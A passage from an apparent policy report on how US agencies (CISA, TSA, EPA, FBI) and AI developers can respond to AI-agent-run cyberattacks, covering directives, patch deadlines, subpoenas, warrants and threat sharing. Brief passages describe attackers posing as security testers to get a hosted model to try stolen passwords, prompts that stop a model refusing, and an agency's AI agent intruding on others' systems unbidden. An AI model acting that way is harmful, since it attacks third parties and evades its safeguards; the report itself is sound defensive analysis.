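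Developers would have some procedural protection, because CISA's procedures for emergency directives must provide for notice to third parties that a directive might affect. However, Congress made clear in 2019 that the Secretary does not have to notify a company before issuing a binding operational directive.

CISA could issue this kind of order for an open-weight model as easily as for a hosted one, because federal agencies, rather than the developer, would have to carry it out. But the order would protect only those agencies. The developer could keep serving everyone else, and attackers could keep using the same model. CISA also could not issue such an order merely because officials disliked a model's answers, since the order's purpose must be information security.

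An agency's own AI agent might also break into other people's systems without being told to. CISA could order the agency to stop the agent if it put the agency's information or systems at risk. The law is less clear if only outsiders are in danger, because emergency directives have to protect agency information and systems. The head of the agency could still have the agent switched off.

Congress can pass a law to permanently ban an app from federal devices, as it did with TikTok in December 2022. That law gave OMB 60 days to write rules for removing the app. Legislation would be too slow for an emergency, but CISA could issue a directive to protect agencies in the meantime.

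### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA has to write a new emergency directive for each new threat. A standing order can set deadlines in advance. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies how quickly to fix a flaw according to four factors:

- whether outsiders can reach the affected system over the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
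- whether an attacker could automate every step needed to exploit it
- whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the system.

CISA publishes its answers to the last three for each catalogued flaw, and agencies have to work out the first for themselves, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for finding vulnerabilities. The factors can combine in 16 ways, and the directive gives each combination a deadline. Tenable describes five tiers:

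| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for intruders | Attackers have exploited the flaw, and it gives total control |
| Three days | Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, but it meets the other three criteria |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers have exploited |
| 60 days | An internal system with a flaw that attackers could automate but that gives only partial control |
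| Next system upgrade | The flaw meets none of the four criteria |

Accounts differ on which flaws belong in the top tier. Butera told reporters that a flaw needs at least three of the four attributes to get a three-day deadline. Suppose attackers have exploited a flaw that gives total control of an internal server, but they cannot automate the attack. That flaw has only two of the attributes, so it would get three days in Tenable's account but not in Butera's. Both accounts give three days to a flaw with all four. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* explains that agencies must also carry out a "forensic triage" for such a flaw, a quick check for signs that someone has already broken in.

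The check is necessary because a patch generally does not remove an intruder who has already broken in, as CISA warns in a press release reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

The new directive replaces two earlier ones. A 2021 directive usually gave agencies two weeks to fix any recently catalogued flaw that attackers had exploited, and six months to fix older flaws. It treated a flaw on a public website and one on an isolated internal machine as equally urgent.

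An agency may get more time to patch a vulnerable system if it takes the system off the internet. The deadline can also become shorter at once if CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which lets CISA speed up agencies' work during an attack without writing a new directive.

AI was one of CISA's main reasons for the change. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Butera said that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously. According to CyberScoop, CISA also linked the directive to an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before.

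CISA argues that agencies can fix the worst flaws faster if they stop rushing to fix the rest. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* reports that CISA tested this idea at one large civilian agency, where only 1% of "vulnerability instances" fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An instance is one flaw on one machine, so the same flaw on 500 laptops counts 500 times. At that rate, an agency with 300,000 instances would still have 3,000 in the urgent group.

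These percentages come from a single agency, and AI could change them. AI agents may be able to automate attacks that once needed a skilled person at some step. As these agents improve, more flaws will meet the third criterion, and more will meet the second once attackers start using them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, expects frequent three-day deadlines. CISA should regularly publish these figures for every agency, because its case for sorting flaws this way depends on the urgent group staying small.

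CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines, which do not take effect until 7 December 2026. The wave of AI-run attacks in autumn 2026 therefore came before agencies had to meet the deadlines.

### Whether agencies obey

The best recent evidence on compliance, a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, is discouraging. The review examined a December 2024 directive that told agencies to adopt certain cloud security settings by June 2025, such as requiring staff to log in with more than a password. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of the 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 were still not fully compliant in February 2026.

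The inspector general counted an agency as noncompliant if it had failed to adopt even one mandatory policy, whether it was missing a single setting or had ignored the whole directive. The figures therefore do not measure how exposed the average agency was, but they show that most agencies can miss a binding deadline by eight months.

The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation". The law calls these orders compulsory but sets no penalty for agencies that fail to comply. CISA cannot fine an agency, take over its network or dismiss its chief information officer. Title 44 makes OMB responsible for holding agencies to account, and OMB can use their budgets to do it. Cutting the budget of an agency that is already short of security staff could easily make its security worse.

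An older directive suggests that checking whether agencies comply may matter more than punishing them when they don't. In 2015, the department told agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days. GAO reported in 2020 that agencies did not always meet this deadline but that compliance had reached 87% by 2017. CISA's predecessor scanned the systems itself, so it did not have to rely on agencies' word that they had fixed the flaws. The law on enforcement was much the same then as it is now.

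Jeanette Manfra, then a senior CISA official, told the trade magazine FCW that being able to measure compliance independently was "very important to us", because agencies' own reports had not always been reliable (*DHS grapples with cyber enforcement*, 2019). GAO found that DHS checked agencies' work under some directives but not others. Websites are easier to check from outside than settings inside an agency's cloud account, which may partly explain why the 2015 directive worked better than the cloud directive.

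CISA's tools for monitoring agencies' systems are incomplete. Its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme helps agencies find weaknesses, and officials from 22 of 23 agencies told GAO that it had helped them reduce their exposure to known flaws. But 21 agencies had not fully set up the programme's tools for network security and data protection.

Agencies may comply better with emergency directives than with standing ones, because emergency directives require fewer actions and get senior officials' attention. According to CISA, agencies carried out the SolarWinds directive within days, though removing one product is much simpler than changing dozens of settings.

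In October 2026, a coalition urged CISA to issue another standing directive, this one for operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery such as pumps and ventilation (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). One is needed, since attackers had disrupted water systems that summer by changing the passwords on such equipment. But auditors had already found that agencies were not meeting existing requirements for this equipment. A new directive would do more good if CISA could check the results itself.

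### Is three days too slow?

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, studied 138 flaws first known to have been exploited in 2023 and found that attackers had used 97 of them before a patch was available. For the rest, the average time from patch to first attack was five days, compared with 32 in 2021 and 2022. These figures predate the recent improvement in AI agents, so they probably understate the speed of attacks in 2026. Tenable warns that exploitation can now begin within hours of disclosure.

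Most defenders are much slower than that. According to a 2026 Verizon report cited by two CISA officials whom CyberScoop quotes, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's exploited catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days. Attackers may have got in at any point before a flaw was fixed. These figures cover organisations in general, so federal agencies may be faster or slower.

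Suppose a company releases a patch at 6 p.m. on a Friday for a flaw that meets all four of CISA's criteria. By midnight, a gang's AI agents have used the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw. A federal agency installs the patch at 2 p.m. on Monday, well within its deadline. The agents could have had access for 62 hours, more than enough time to steal data and create new accounts. The required check for intruders might detect the intrusion, but it couldn't recover any stolen data.

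CISA responds that a shorter deadline only helps if agencies can meet it. Asked whether three days was realistic, Butera said that CISA had considered what agencies could manage and had therefore decided against a 24-hour deadline. Staff need time to test a patch, because a faulty one can take down the service it was meant to protect.

Others think even three days is too ambitious. Lawyers at Wiley call the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to a three-day schedule today. The cloud directive somewhat supports these doubts, since most agencies missed its six-month deadline.

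CISA is right to sort flaws by risk. Agencies that tried to patch everything within a day would miss most of their deadlines, might break important systems, and would have less time for the few flaws that AI agents are most likely to exploit. But three days is still too long to leave a system exposed when attackers can take complete control of it automatically.

CISA could deal with this by setting separate deadlines for blocking attackers and installing the patch. If a flaw met all four criteria, an agency would have perhaps six hours to take the affected system off the internet or restrict who could reach it, and then three days to test and install the patch. Agencies already have some reason to do this, because taking a system offline can give them more time. CISA could make it compulsory without a new law, since Title 44 lets binding operational directives cover "the mitigation of exigent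 risks".

The rule would disrupt services for the public. A benefits website might go down for a weekend because of a flaw that nobody ended up exploiting, so agencies would need to decide in advance which systems they could safely disconnect and how to serve people without them. But the rule would also help with flaws that have no patch yet. Wiley points out that CISA's guidance does not address these flaws.

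## Protecting private networks that CISA cannot command

CISA can order a federal department to take a vulnerable website offline, but it can only warn a private hospital with the same flaw and offer to help. Other parts of the government have stronger powers. A few regulators can give orders to companies in their industries, and the FBI can ask a judge for permission to delete malware from private computers. These powers cover fewer situations, and officials have often needed weeks or months to use them.

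| Tool | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories and the list of exploited flaws | CISA's statutory role in sharing threat information | Anyone who reads them, with no duty to act | Hours to publish, often weeks before owners act |
| Technical help | Title 6 of the U.S. Code | Organisations that ask for it | Depends on how many staff are free |
| Subpoena to identify a device's owner | A 2021 amendment to Title 6 | Internet providers and others with customer records | CISA must warn the owner within seven days of getting the name |
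| Security directive from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Title 49 of the U.S. Code | Pipelines, railways and other transport companies | No waiting period, but the first pipeline order took 20 days |
| Emergency order to a power or water company | Federal Power Act; Safe Drinking Water Act | Companies in those two industries | At once, if the legal conditions are met |
| FBI warrant to remove malicious software | Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure | Infected computers that the warrant covers | Weeks or months of preparation |

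### Advice that companies may ignore

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue sets deadlines for federal agencies, but companies can use it as a free list of what to fix first. CISA adds a flaw once the flaw has an official identifier, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. These criteria keep the list short enough to be useful, but attackers may already have hit the first victims by the time a flaw appears on it. Many companies are also slow to act on the list, as Verizon's figures showed.

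An advisory can cover more than a single flaw. On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a small industrial computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves. The agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, chiefly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

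The agencies present the use of AI as a fact but do not explain how they established it. They might have recovered the scripts, or a developer might have shown them its records. They are more cautious about the attackers' purpose, which they say was "likely" to study the targets and prepare to disrupt them later. The weaknesses were already known, but the agencies believe AI greatly reduces the skill and time that attackers need to write working tools, and lets them adapt quickly when defenders respond.

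This puts the campaign among the attacks in which AI helps human attackers, since the advisory does not describe agents choosing their own next steps. Its warning signs include a pattern of connections that looks automated rather than human. That could help an operator notice an intruder, but a script looks equally automated whether an AI or a programmer wrote it. The recommended defences, which include installing updates, restricting access and taking controllers off the internet, would work in either case.

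The agencies urged owners to do all this and encouraged them to report suspicious activity, but ordered none of it. The advisory mentions compulsory reporting only once, where the agencies remind companies already required to report incidents to the Department of Energy to keep doing so.

WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed the warning to utilities the following afternoon, but acting on it would have taken longer. The agencies note that owners who leave their controllers to an outside contractor may not realise that the equipment is exposed. A utility in that position would have to forward the advisory, wait for the contractor to find the controllers, and test an update before installing it on a working plant.

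They may have had time to do so. The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) adds that the attackers were unidentified. But in April, Montgomery (2026) told a House committee that Iranian attacks on this kind of equipment, industrial control systems, were already causing "operational disruption and financial loss", quoting a warning from the FBI and other agencies.

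### Finding the owner and offering help

CISA's advisories do little for owners who never read them. CISA can scan the internet and find an exposed controller, but the scan may give only an IP address. The internet provider knows which customer uses that address, but privacy law restricts what the provider can tell the government.

Congress gave CISA a narrow subpoena power for this problem in a defence law that took effect in January 2021. CISA can use it if it has found a specific vulnerability in an internet-connected system, has reason to believe the system relates to critical infrastructure, and cannot otherwise identify the owner. The statute explicitly covers programmable logic controllers, so exposed Siemens controllers would likely qualify. It excludes home computers, phones and household routers.

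The provider must hand over basic customer details such as a name and address. CISA must coordinate each subpoena with the Justice Department so that a warning does not compromise an investigation. It must notify the owner within seven days of identifying it, and the notice must explain that the owner need not reply. CISA cannot compel an owner, such as a water company, to disconnect the controller.

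Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices. If CISA found 3,000 exposed controllers and could not identify any of the owners, it would need at least 150 subpoenas. In an emergency, it would do better to send the addresses to the providers and ask them to warn their customers, which they can do without revealing anyone's name. CISA could keep the subpoenas for the most dangerous devices and for providers that did not cooperate.

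An owner that knows about the problem can ask CISA for help, but the statute does not guarantee that CISA will send anyone. If AI agents attacked 40 utilities in one night and all 40 asked for a team, CISA would have to choose among them. A plant with locked safety equipment should get help before one that had lost customer records, even if the other plant called first.

CISA is rebuilding this service after losing many of its staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that in October the agency set a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it can do. Arcand (2026) reports in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* that in late November the White House announced CISA would lift limits on hiring, with plans for 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 more. Recruiting and training take time, so most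 of the new employees will probably not be much help this winter.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP, exposed far more organisations than CISA could contact individually. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

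Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before fixes were in place. Several organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

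CISA had the power to order federal civilian agencies to install the fixes or take their PHP sites offline. It could also have listed the flaws as exploited, since its published criteria count attacks on decoys as exploitation. It could not have told PHP's maintainers when to publish the fixes, or made a bank or newspaper install them. Its subpoena power would have been little use against a flaw this widespread, even for websites connected to critical infrastructure.

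CISA would probably have done the most good by calling web-hosting companies. A host that manages its customers' software can update thousands of sites at once, including those whose owners don't know what PHP is. The host would still be acting voluntarily, but it has a good commercial reason to prevent a mass break-in on its own machines.

The absence of mass attacks by 26 October is mildly encouraging for voluntary action. Large organisations accepted some disruption to protect themselves without an order. But the flaws may have been difficult to exploit on a large scale, and five days is a short time to judge by. The BBC and Wikimedia have engineers who can restrict a site at short notice, while a small clinic whose website was built by a contractor six years ago may have nobody it can ask to do this.

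### Orders from industry regulators

Before ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline on 7 May 2021, the federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary. On 27 May, TSA, which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, announced a directive for the operators of about 100 critical pipelines. They had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines within 30 days.

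TSA later extended its reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24, still much shorter than CIRCIA's 72. A regulator with its own authority can therefore require faster reports than CISA can.

TSA announced a second directive on 20 July, 74 days after the attack, requiring specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design. Title 49 lets TSA skip the usual public consultation if it must act immediately to protect transport, and TSA can fine companies that disobey. A directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

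Pipeline companies complained that many of the detailed rules suited office computers better than industrial controls. TSA largely accepted the point, and in July 2022 it reissued the directive to require certain results but let companies choose how to achieve them. The first version shows what can go wrong when officials write technical orders in a hurry, and TSA would have even less time in an attack by AI agents. It could prepare by drafting a few short emergency orders now and asking pipeline engineers to test them.

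Power and water companies are subject to different emergency laws. The Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power companies to take emergency measures if the president declares a grid security emergency. An order lasts up to 15 days, but the Secretary can renew it if the president finds that the emergency continues. The Safe Drinking Water Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue orders when an intentional act may seriously endanger people's health and neither state nor local authorities have acted.

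In the earlier example of a gang whose agents broke into nine water utilities, EPA could probably use this power for the two plants where the agents locked the chemical controls, if the state failed to act. An order to the other seven utilities, which lost only customer records, would be much harder to justify. Both laws seem to be written for human attackers. The electric power law refers to a "malicious act" and the water law to an "intentional act", so neither clearly covers an AI system that nobody told to attack.

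EPA has had less success with permanent rules. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, and water industry groups joined them. A federal appeals court paused the policy, and EPA withdrew it that October. A 2018 law still requires water utilities above a certain size to assess their own cyber risks, but EPA has nothing as flexible as TSA's directives for telling them what to fix.

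### Removing malicious software with a warrant

The FBI can sometimes remove malware from a private computer without the owner's consent. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers whom the department linked to the Chinese government had used this version of PlugX to control the machines and steal information. Many owners did not know their computers were infected.

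French police and Sekoia, a French security company, found a way to make the PlugX malware delete itself. The FBI tested the method and reported that it did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI used it to remove PlugX under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. It then notified the computers' owners through their internet providers.

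A 2016 change to Rule 41 allows one court to approve work on computers across the country. A judge can authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal court districts when the investigation concerns certain computer crimes. Agents normally have to carry out a warrant within 14 days, so a longer operation needs several warrants. They must also make reasonable efforts to tell the owners about the search.

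Some people object to the government changing private computers without asking. The objection is strongest for industrial equipment, where an unexpected change could stop a machine. It is better for agents to get consent first where they can, but they could not quickly have reached thousands of owners who did not know their computers were infected. The intrusion on owners was fairly small because a judge had approved the operation, it had been tested, and its only task was to delete one program.

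This method would work against some AI-run attacks. If agents put the same program on 6,000 machines, the FBI could delete every copy once it understood the program. But the agents might write a different program for each victim, or rely on stolen passwords and leave nothing to delete. A judge can approve an urgent warrant within hours, but analysing the software and testing a safe way to remove it usually take much longer. The FBI may be able to speed this up with AI. Deleting the program also does not fix the weakness that let the attackers in.

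### Companies authorised to hack criminals

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum aimed at the attackers' computers rather than the victims'. It sets up a programme for approved American companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security oversee the programme.

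Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) explain in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* that the directors can approve two kinds of operation. In surveillance operations, companies secretly enter foreign systems to collect intelligence or prepare for later action. In effects operations, they disrupt or destroy systems or data. The directors may not approve any operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people or that would count as a use of force under international law. Each company must sign a contract and put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the rules.

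The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or US interests. It cannot be part of a foreign government or work wholly under one's direction. A group that only receives a government's support can still be a target, unless there is "clear intelligence" that the government controls it. In a case like the one Anthropic reported, the directors would have to examine the group's ties to the Chinese state before approving action against it.

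The programme could help during an AI-run attack if a company was already watching the gang and had found the server running its agents. Shutting down that server would stop the agents that depended on it and might protect victims nobody had yet identified, but copies running elsewhere would continue. The company might need a court's approval first if the gang rented its servers in the United States or the operation affected an American in some other way.

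Officials would also have to identify the gang, check for links to a government, assess the risk of injuries and make sure the company would not destroy an FBI source of evidence. They are unlikely to finish all that within the few hours AI agents may need. The programme would be much faster if officials approved operations against known gangs in advance and the directors only had to confirm that the facts had not changed.

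Another provision, which might help sooner, requires a participating company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure to tell the programme's coordination centre immediately. The centre must then notify the Attorney General. Clarke and colleagues describe no similar duty to tell CISA or the intended victim. The programme's procedures should require both notifications, unless a warning would endanger someone.

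These procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October. Clarke and colleagues list several legal questions to be resolved in them, including which statutes permit the operations, whether constitutional limits on government searches apply to the companies, and who is liable if an approved operation goes wrong. The answers will affect which companies take part. Harding (2026) argues in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that much will depend on whether the programme matches the risks companies are willing to take. A company with customers abroad might reasonably worry about retaliation or prosecution there.

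### Whether operators should have to obey

The Trump administration has mostly avoided imposing new duties on infrastructure companies. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promises to streamline regulation and avoid a "costly checklist" approach, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a press release that cannot by itself bind a company, described a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems.

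Arcand's report on the same effort mentions no duties for companies. Besides the hiring at CISA, it describes a reorganisation of White House staff and a planned cyber defence initiative from the Justice Department and the FBI. The initiative, probably the Countershift campaign, was to follow Operation Winter SHIELD, a list of ten steps that organisations can take to protect themselves.

The main argument for compulsion is that a company does not pay the full cost of its weak security. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) observes that the public often shares the risks to privately owned infrastructure. When Colonial shut its pipeline, drivers and businesses along the East Coast paid for part of the disruption. A company that compares only its own losses with the price of better defences will tend to spend too little on them. AI agents make this worse because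 they can cheaply attack small companies that once seemed too unimportant to target.

Voluntary cooperation has practical advantages. Companies may speak more openly to officials who cannot punish them, and engineers can adapt advice to their own plant. Orders also do not guarantee results, as federal agencies' response to the cloud directive showed. A town utility with one IT employee would probably do no better if ordered to act. Such utilities need money and technical help before fines would help much.

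Companies sometimes want rules to be better coordinated rather than reduced. A 2025 GAO report found that they wanted a single cyber authority and standard definitions, and wanted regulators to accept compliance with one another's rules, according to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*. These changes would remove much of the duplicated paperwork but leave the duties in place.

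Cooperation should remain the normal approach, but Congress should add a narrow emergency power for critical infrastructure. If attackers were exploiting a type of industrial equipment, the sector's regulator could order operators to disconnect it from the internet within a few hours. Disconnecting equipment is usually quicker than patching it and easier to reverse. In the Siemens case, the agencies were already urging owners to disconnect.

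The order should expire after 15 days, as orders to power companies do, unless the regulator renews it. An operator should be able to refuse if disconnection would endanger people, provided it explains why and takes other precautions. Some small utilities control distant pumps over the internet and would have to send staff to run them by hand, so the government should help pay for the overtime. Congress should not extend the power to ordinary websites like those affected by PHP2Shell, because the harm from most of them is smaller and nobody could enforce an order against millions of owners.

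The regulator would also need to know whom to call. TSA's first pipeline directive required every company to name someone who would answer at any hour. Congress could require the same of power and water companies now, at little cost, even if it never agreed on the emergency authority.

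## Sharing information with AI developers

If attackers are running their agents on a hosted AI model, the developer's records may list every organisation they have tried to break into. CISA has no general power to demand those records. Investigators can ask a court for them, but in the first hours officials mostly have to ask the company, whose lawyers must decide what it can safely hand over. CISA published a playbook for this kind of voluntary sharing in January 2025, and a 2015 law protects companies that share threat information. Congress has let that law lapse twice, and it was due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

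### Two exercises in 2024

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. CISA ran them through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its group for planning with companies and foreign partners. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to a CISA press release. OpenAI and Nvidia also took part.

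Clayton Romans, who helped run the JCDC, said at the time that hackers could use AI to speed up and scale their attacks, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But the participants practised for an incident involving an "AI-enabled system", meaning a product or network with AI built in. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, which included finding out what companies could share about such an incident and how they would handle one that unfolded in several stages. In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations.

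### What the playbook asks for

CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is voluntary and is written for companies that build, supply or use AI. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or created, or of the information on either. The definition clearly covers the theft of a model's weights. It fits poorly when a gang opens an ordinary account and uses the model to attack a water company, because the AI system is working normally and neither enables nor created the water company's network.

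The playbook includes a checklist of what to send CISA, which runs from the first detection of an incident to its technical analysis. Suppose a developer finds that the gang in the earlier example is using its hosted model to attack sixty water utilities. Under simplified headings, its report might look like this:

| Question | The developer's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Three customer accounts are using our model to run agents that break into American water utilities |
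| How did you notice? | At 02:20 our monitoring flagged an account that had tried one password at 14 utilities in six minutes |
| Which AI system is involved? | Our programming agent; our own network and the model's weights seem unaffected |
| Who are the targets? | Sixty utilities (list attached); the agents reported getting into 11 |
| How did the attackers work? | They posed as security testers, then had the model try stolen passwords |
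| What traces did they leave? | Four internet addresses, a file name that appears on each server, and the times of the logins |
| What is the harm? | The agents copied customer records and may have locked the chemical controls at two plants |
| What have you done? | We closed the accounts at 03:05 and saved their records for the past 11 days |
| Whom have you told? | The FBI, at 03:20 |
| Who may see this? | Any water utility may have the traces; only CISA and the FBI may have the account details |

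The developer could send this information by early morning. The list of targets is the most valuable item, because 51 of the utilities have no intrusion to report and may not know that anyone attacked them.

CISA would have to check the claim of 11 intrusions, since the gang got into only nine. As in Anthropic's 2025 case, officials should treat the agents' notes only as leads.

Closing the accounts would stop these agents almost at once, but it would not unlock the chemical controls or make the stolen passwords safe again. The gang could also connect its program to another company's model or an open-weight one and carry on, so CISA still has to warn the utilities.

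### What happens to a report

According to the playbook, CISA may compare a report with information from other sources, pass technical details to other agencies and JCDC partners, warn likely victims and publish an advisory. In a serious case, it may also bring the affected companies and agencies together for closer coordination. CISA does not commit to a deadline for any of these steps.

The sender can limit who sees the report by using the Traffic Light Protocol, an international set of labels:

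- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share within their own organisation with people who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them share with clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to share it.

These labels are a convention, so they work only if recipients respect them. A strict label can also delay warnings. If the developer marked its whole report TLP:RED, the CISA employee who received it would have to ask permission before sending the attackers' internet addresses to the sixty utilities. It would be better to put the addresses and file name on a separate page marked TLP:GREEN and keep the stricter label for the account details. The developer should also say in advance that CISA may tell each utility about the attack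 on it.

### Does the playbook suit attacks by AI?

A developer can use the playbook to report an AI-run attack, and CISA would be very unlikely to reject the report for not fitting the definition. The checklist covers most of what CISA would need from the developer. But the playbook mainly addresses threats "targeting AI models", as Sam Kinch of the security company Tanium writes in the CyberScoop opinion piece *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*.

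The checklist's main weakness is that it starts with a company that has noticed something. In an AI-run attack, the victim will often notice first, and officials will need to ask the developers for information. For example, CISA might know that an intruder connected to a hospital from a certain internet address at 03:50 and made nine changes in four seconds. It could send that address and those times to five or six large developers and ask whether any of their accounts matched.

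A match would be easy to find if the attackers used the same server to contact the model and break into the hospital, since the developer and the hospital would have recorded the same IP address. If the attackers used separate servers, the developer would have to search for the hospital's name or for commands whose timing matched the attack. Neither approach would work if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines. CISA should update the playbook with a standard form for requesting these searches, and developers should agree in advance on how quickly they will respond.

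The agencies and developers also need to agree, before an incident, when to close an attacker's account immediately and when to watch it first. If the attacker's AI agents are locking the controls of water plants, the developer should close the account and preserve the evidence. A short delay may reveal more victims when the agents are only scanning for weaknesses.

It is unclear how quickly CISA would pass a report on. Kinch, who previously worked for the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command, writes that reports from companies and local governments have often taken weeks or months to get from the department to key federal partners, but he gives no figures. By contrast, a 2023 review by inspectors general found that agencies had shared threat information in a "timely and adequate manner", according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*.

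Both could be right about different kinds of information. Computers can share an internet address in seconds, but a person has to read a developer's account of what its customers were doing and decide who needs it. In the water example, most of the value comes from that kind of account.

CISA does not appear to have published a second edition of the playbook, although Kinch expected regular updates during 2025. There is little public evidence that anyone has used the playbook in a real incident, but JCDC members usually share information in confidence, so some may have used it without disclosing it. Anthropic's public report on the 2025 spying campaign does not mention the playbook.

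### What the 2015 law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 information-sharing law") lets companies share two kinds of information with the government and with each other, but does not require them to share anything.

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The law's examples include a method of exploiting a vulnerability, a way of tricking an authorised user into letting an intruder in, the channel attackers use to control their software, and the harm an incident has caused. The definition also covers "any other attribute" of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

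A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat when applied to a computer system, such as a rule that blocks the gang's file name. The law excludes measures that damage other people's systems or enter them without permission, so a program that broke into the gang's server and wiped it would not count.

A company that follows the law's rules gets several protections:

- Nobody can sue it for sharing or receiving the information.
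- Competitors do not break federal antitrust law by exchanging it.
- The public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators cannot use it to penalise the company's lawful activities.
- The company does not give up trade secrets or legal privilege by sharing it.

To be protected from lawsuits when it shares information with the government, a company generally has to use the process that the Department of Homeland Security runs for receiving it. A developer that talks only to the FBI may lose this protection but keep the others. The easiest solution is to send the same report to CISA when it calls the FBI.

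The law protects the company from liability only for sharing information. One of the water utilities could still sue the developer for letting the gang use its model, though the utility would need a legal basis for the claim.

Before sharing, a company must remove, by hand or with software, personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Suppose the gang's agents copied 30,000 customers' names from a utility and the developer has the file. The developer should remove the names but can tell CISA that the agents took 30,000 customer records, because that describes the harm. Federal agencies must protect personal data too, and the inspectors general found that the agencies had removed it before passing information on.

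These protections have not been enough to keep companies and agencies sharing information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators exchanged through CISA's automated system fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, while the law was fully in force. CISA has worked to improve the quality and timeliness of the data, according to GAO, and has agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to make its sharing tool easier for agencies to use.

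### Prompts, account details and model behaviour

The 2015 law predates ChatGPT by seven years and does not mention AI. AI developers therefore have to fit their records into definitions meant for things like malicious software and internet addresses.

A prompt, the text that a user sends to a model, would probably count as an indicator if it gave an agent instructions for breaking into a particular server. The developer could share the part needed to explain the method, but the law would not clearly cover the customer's entire history with the model. It is less clear whether a prompt that only stops the model from refusing would count. The law covers methods of defeating a "security control", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a model's refusal is one.

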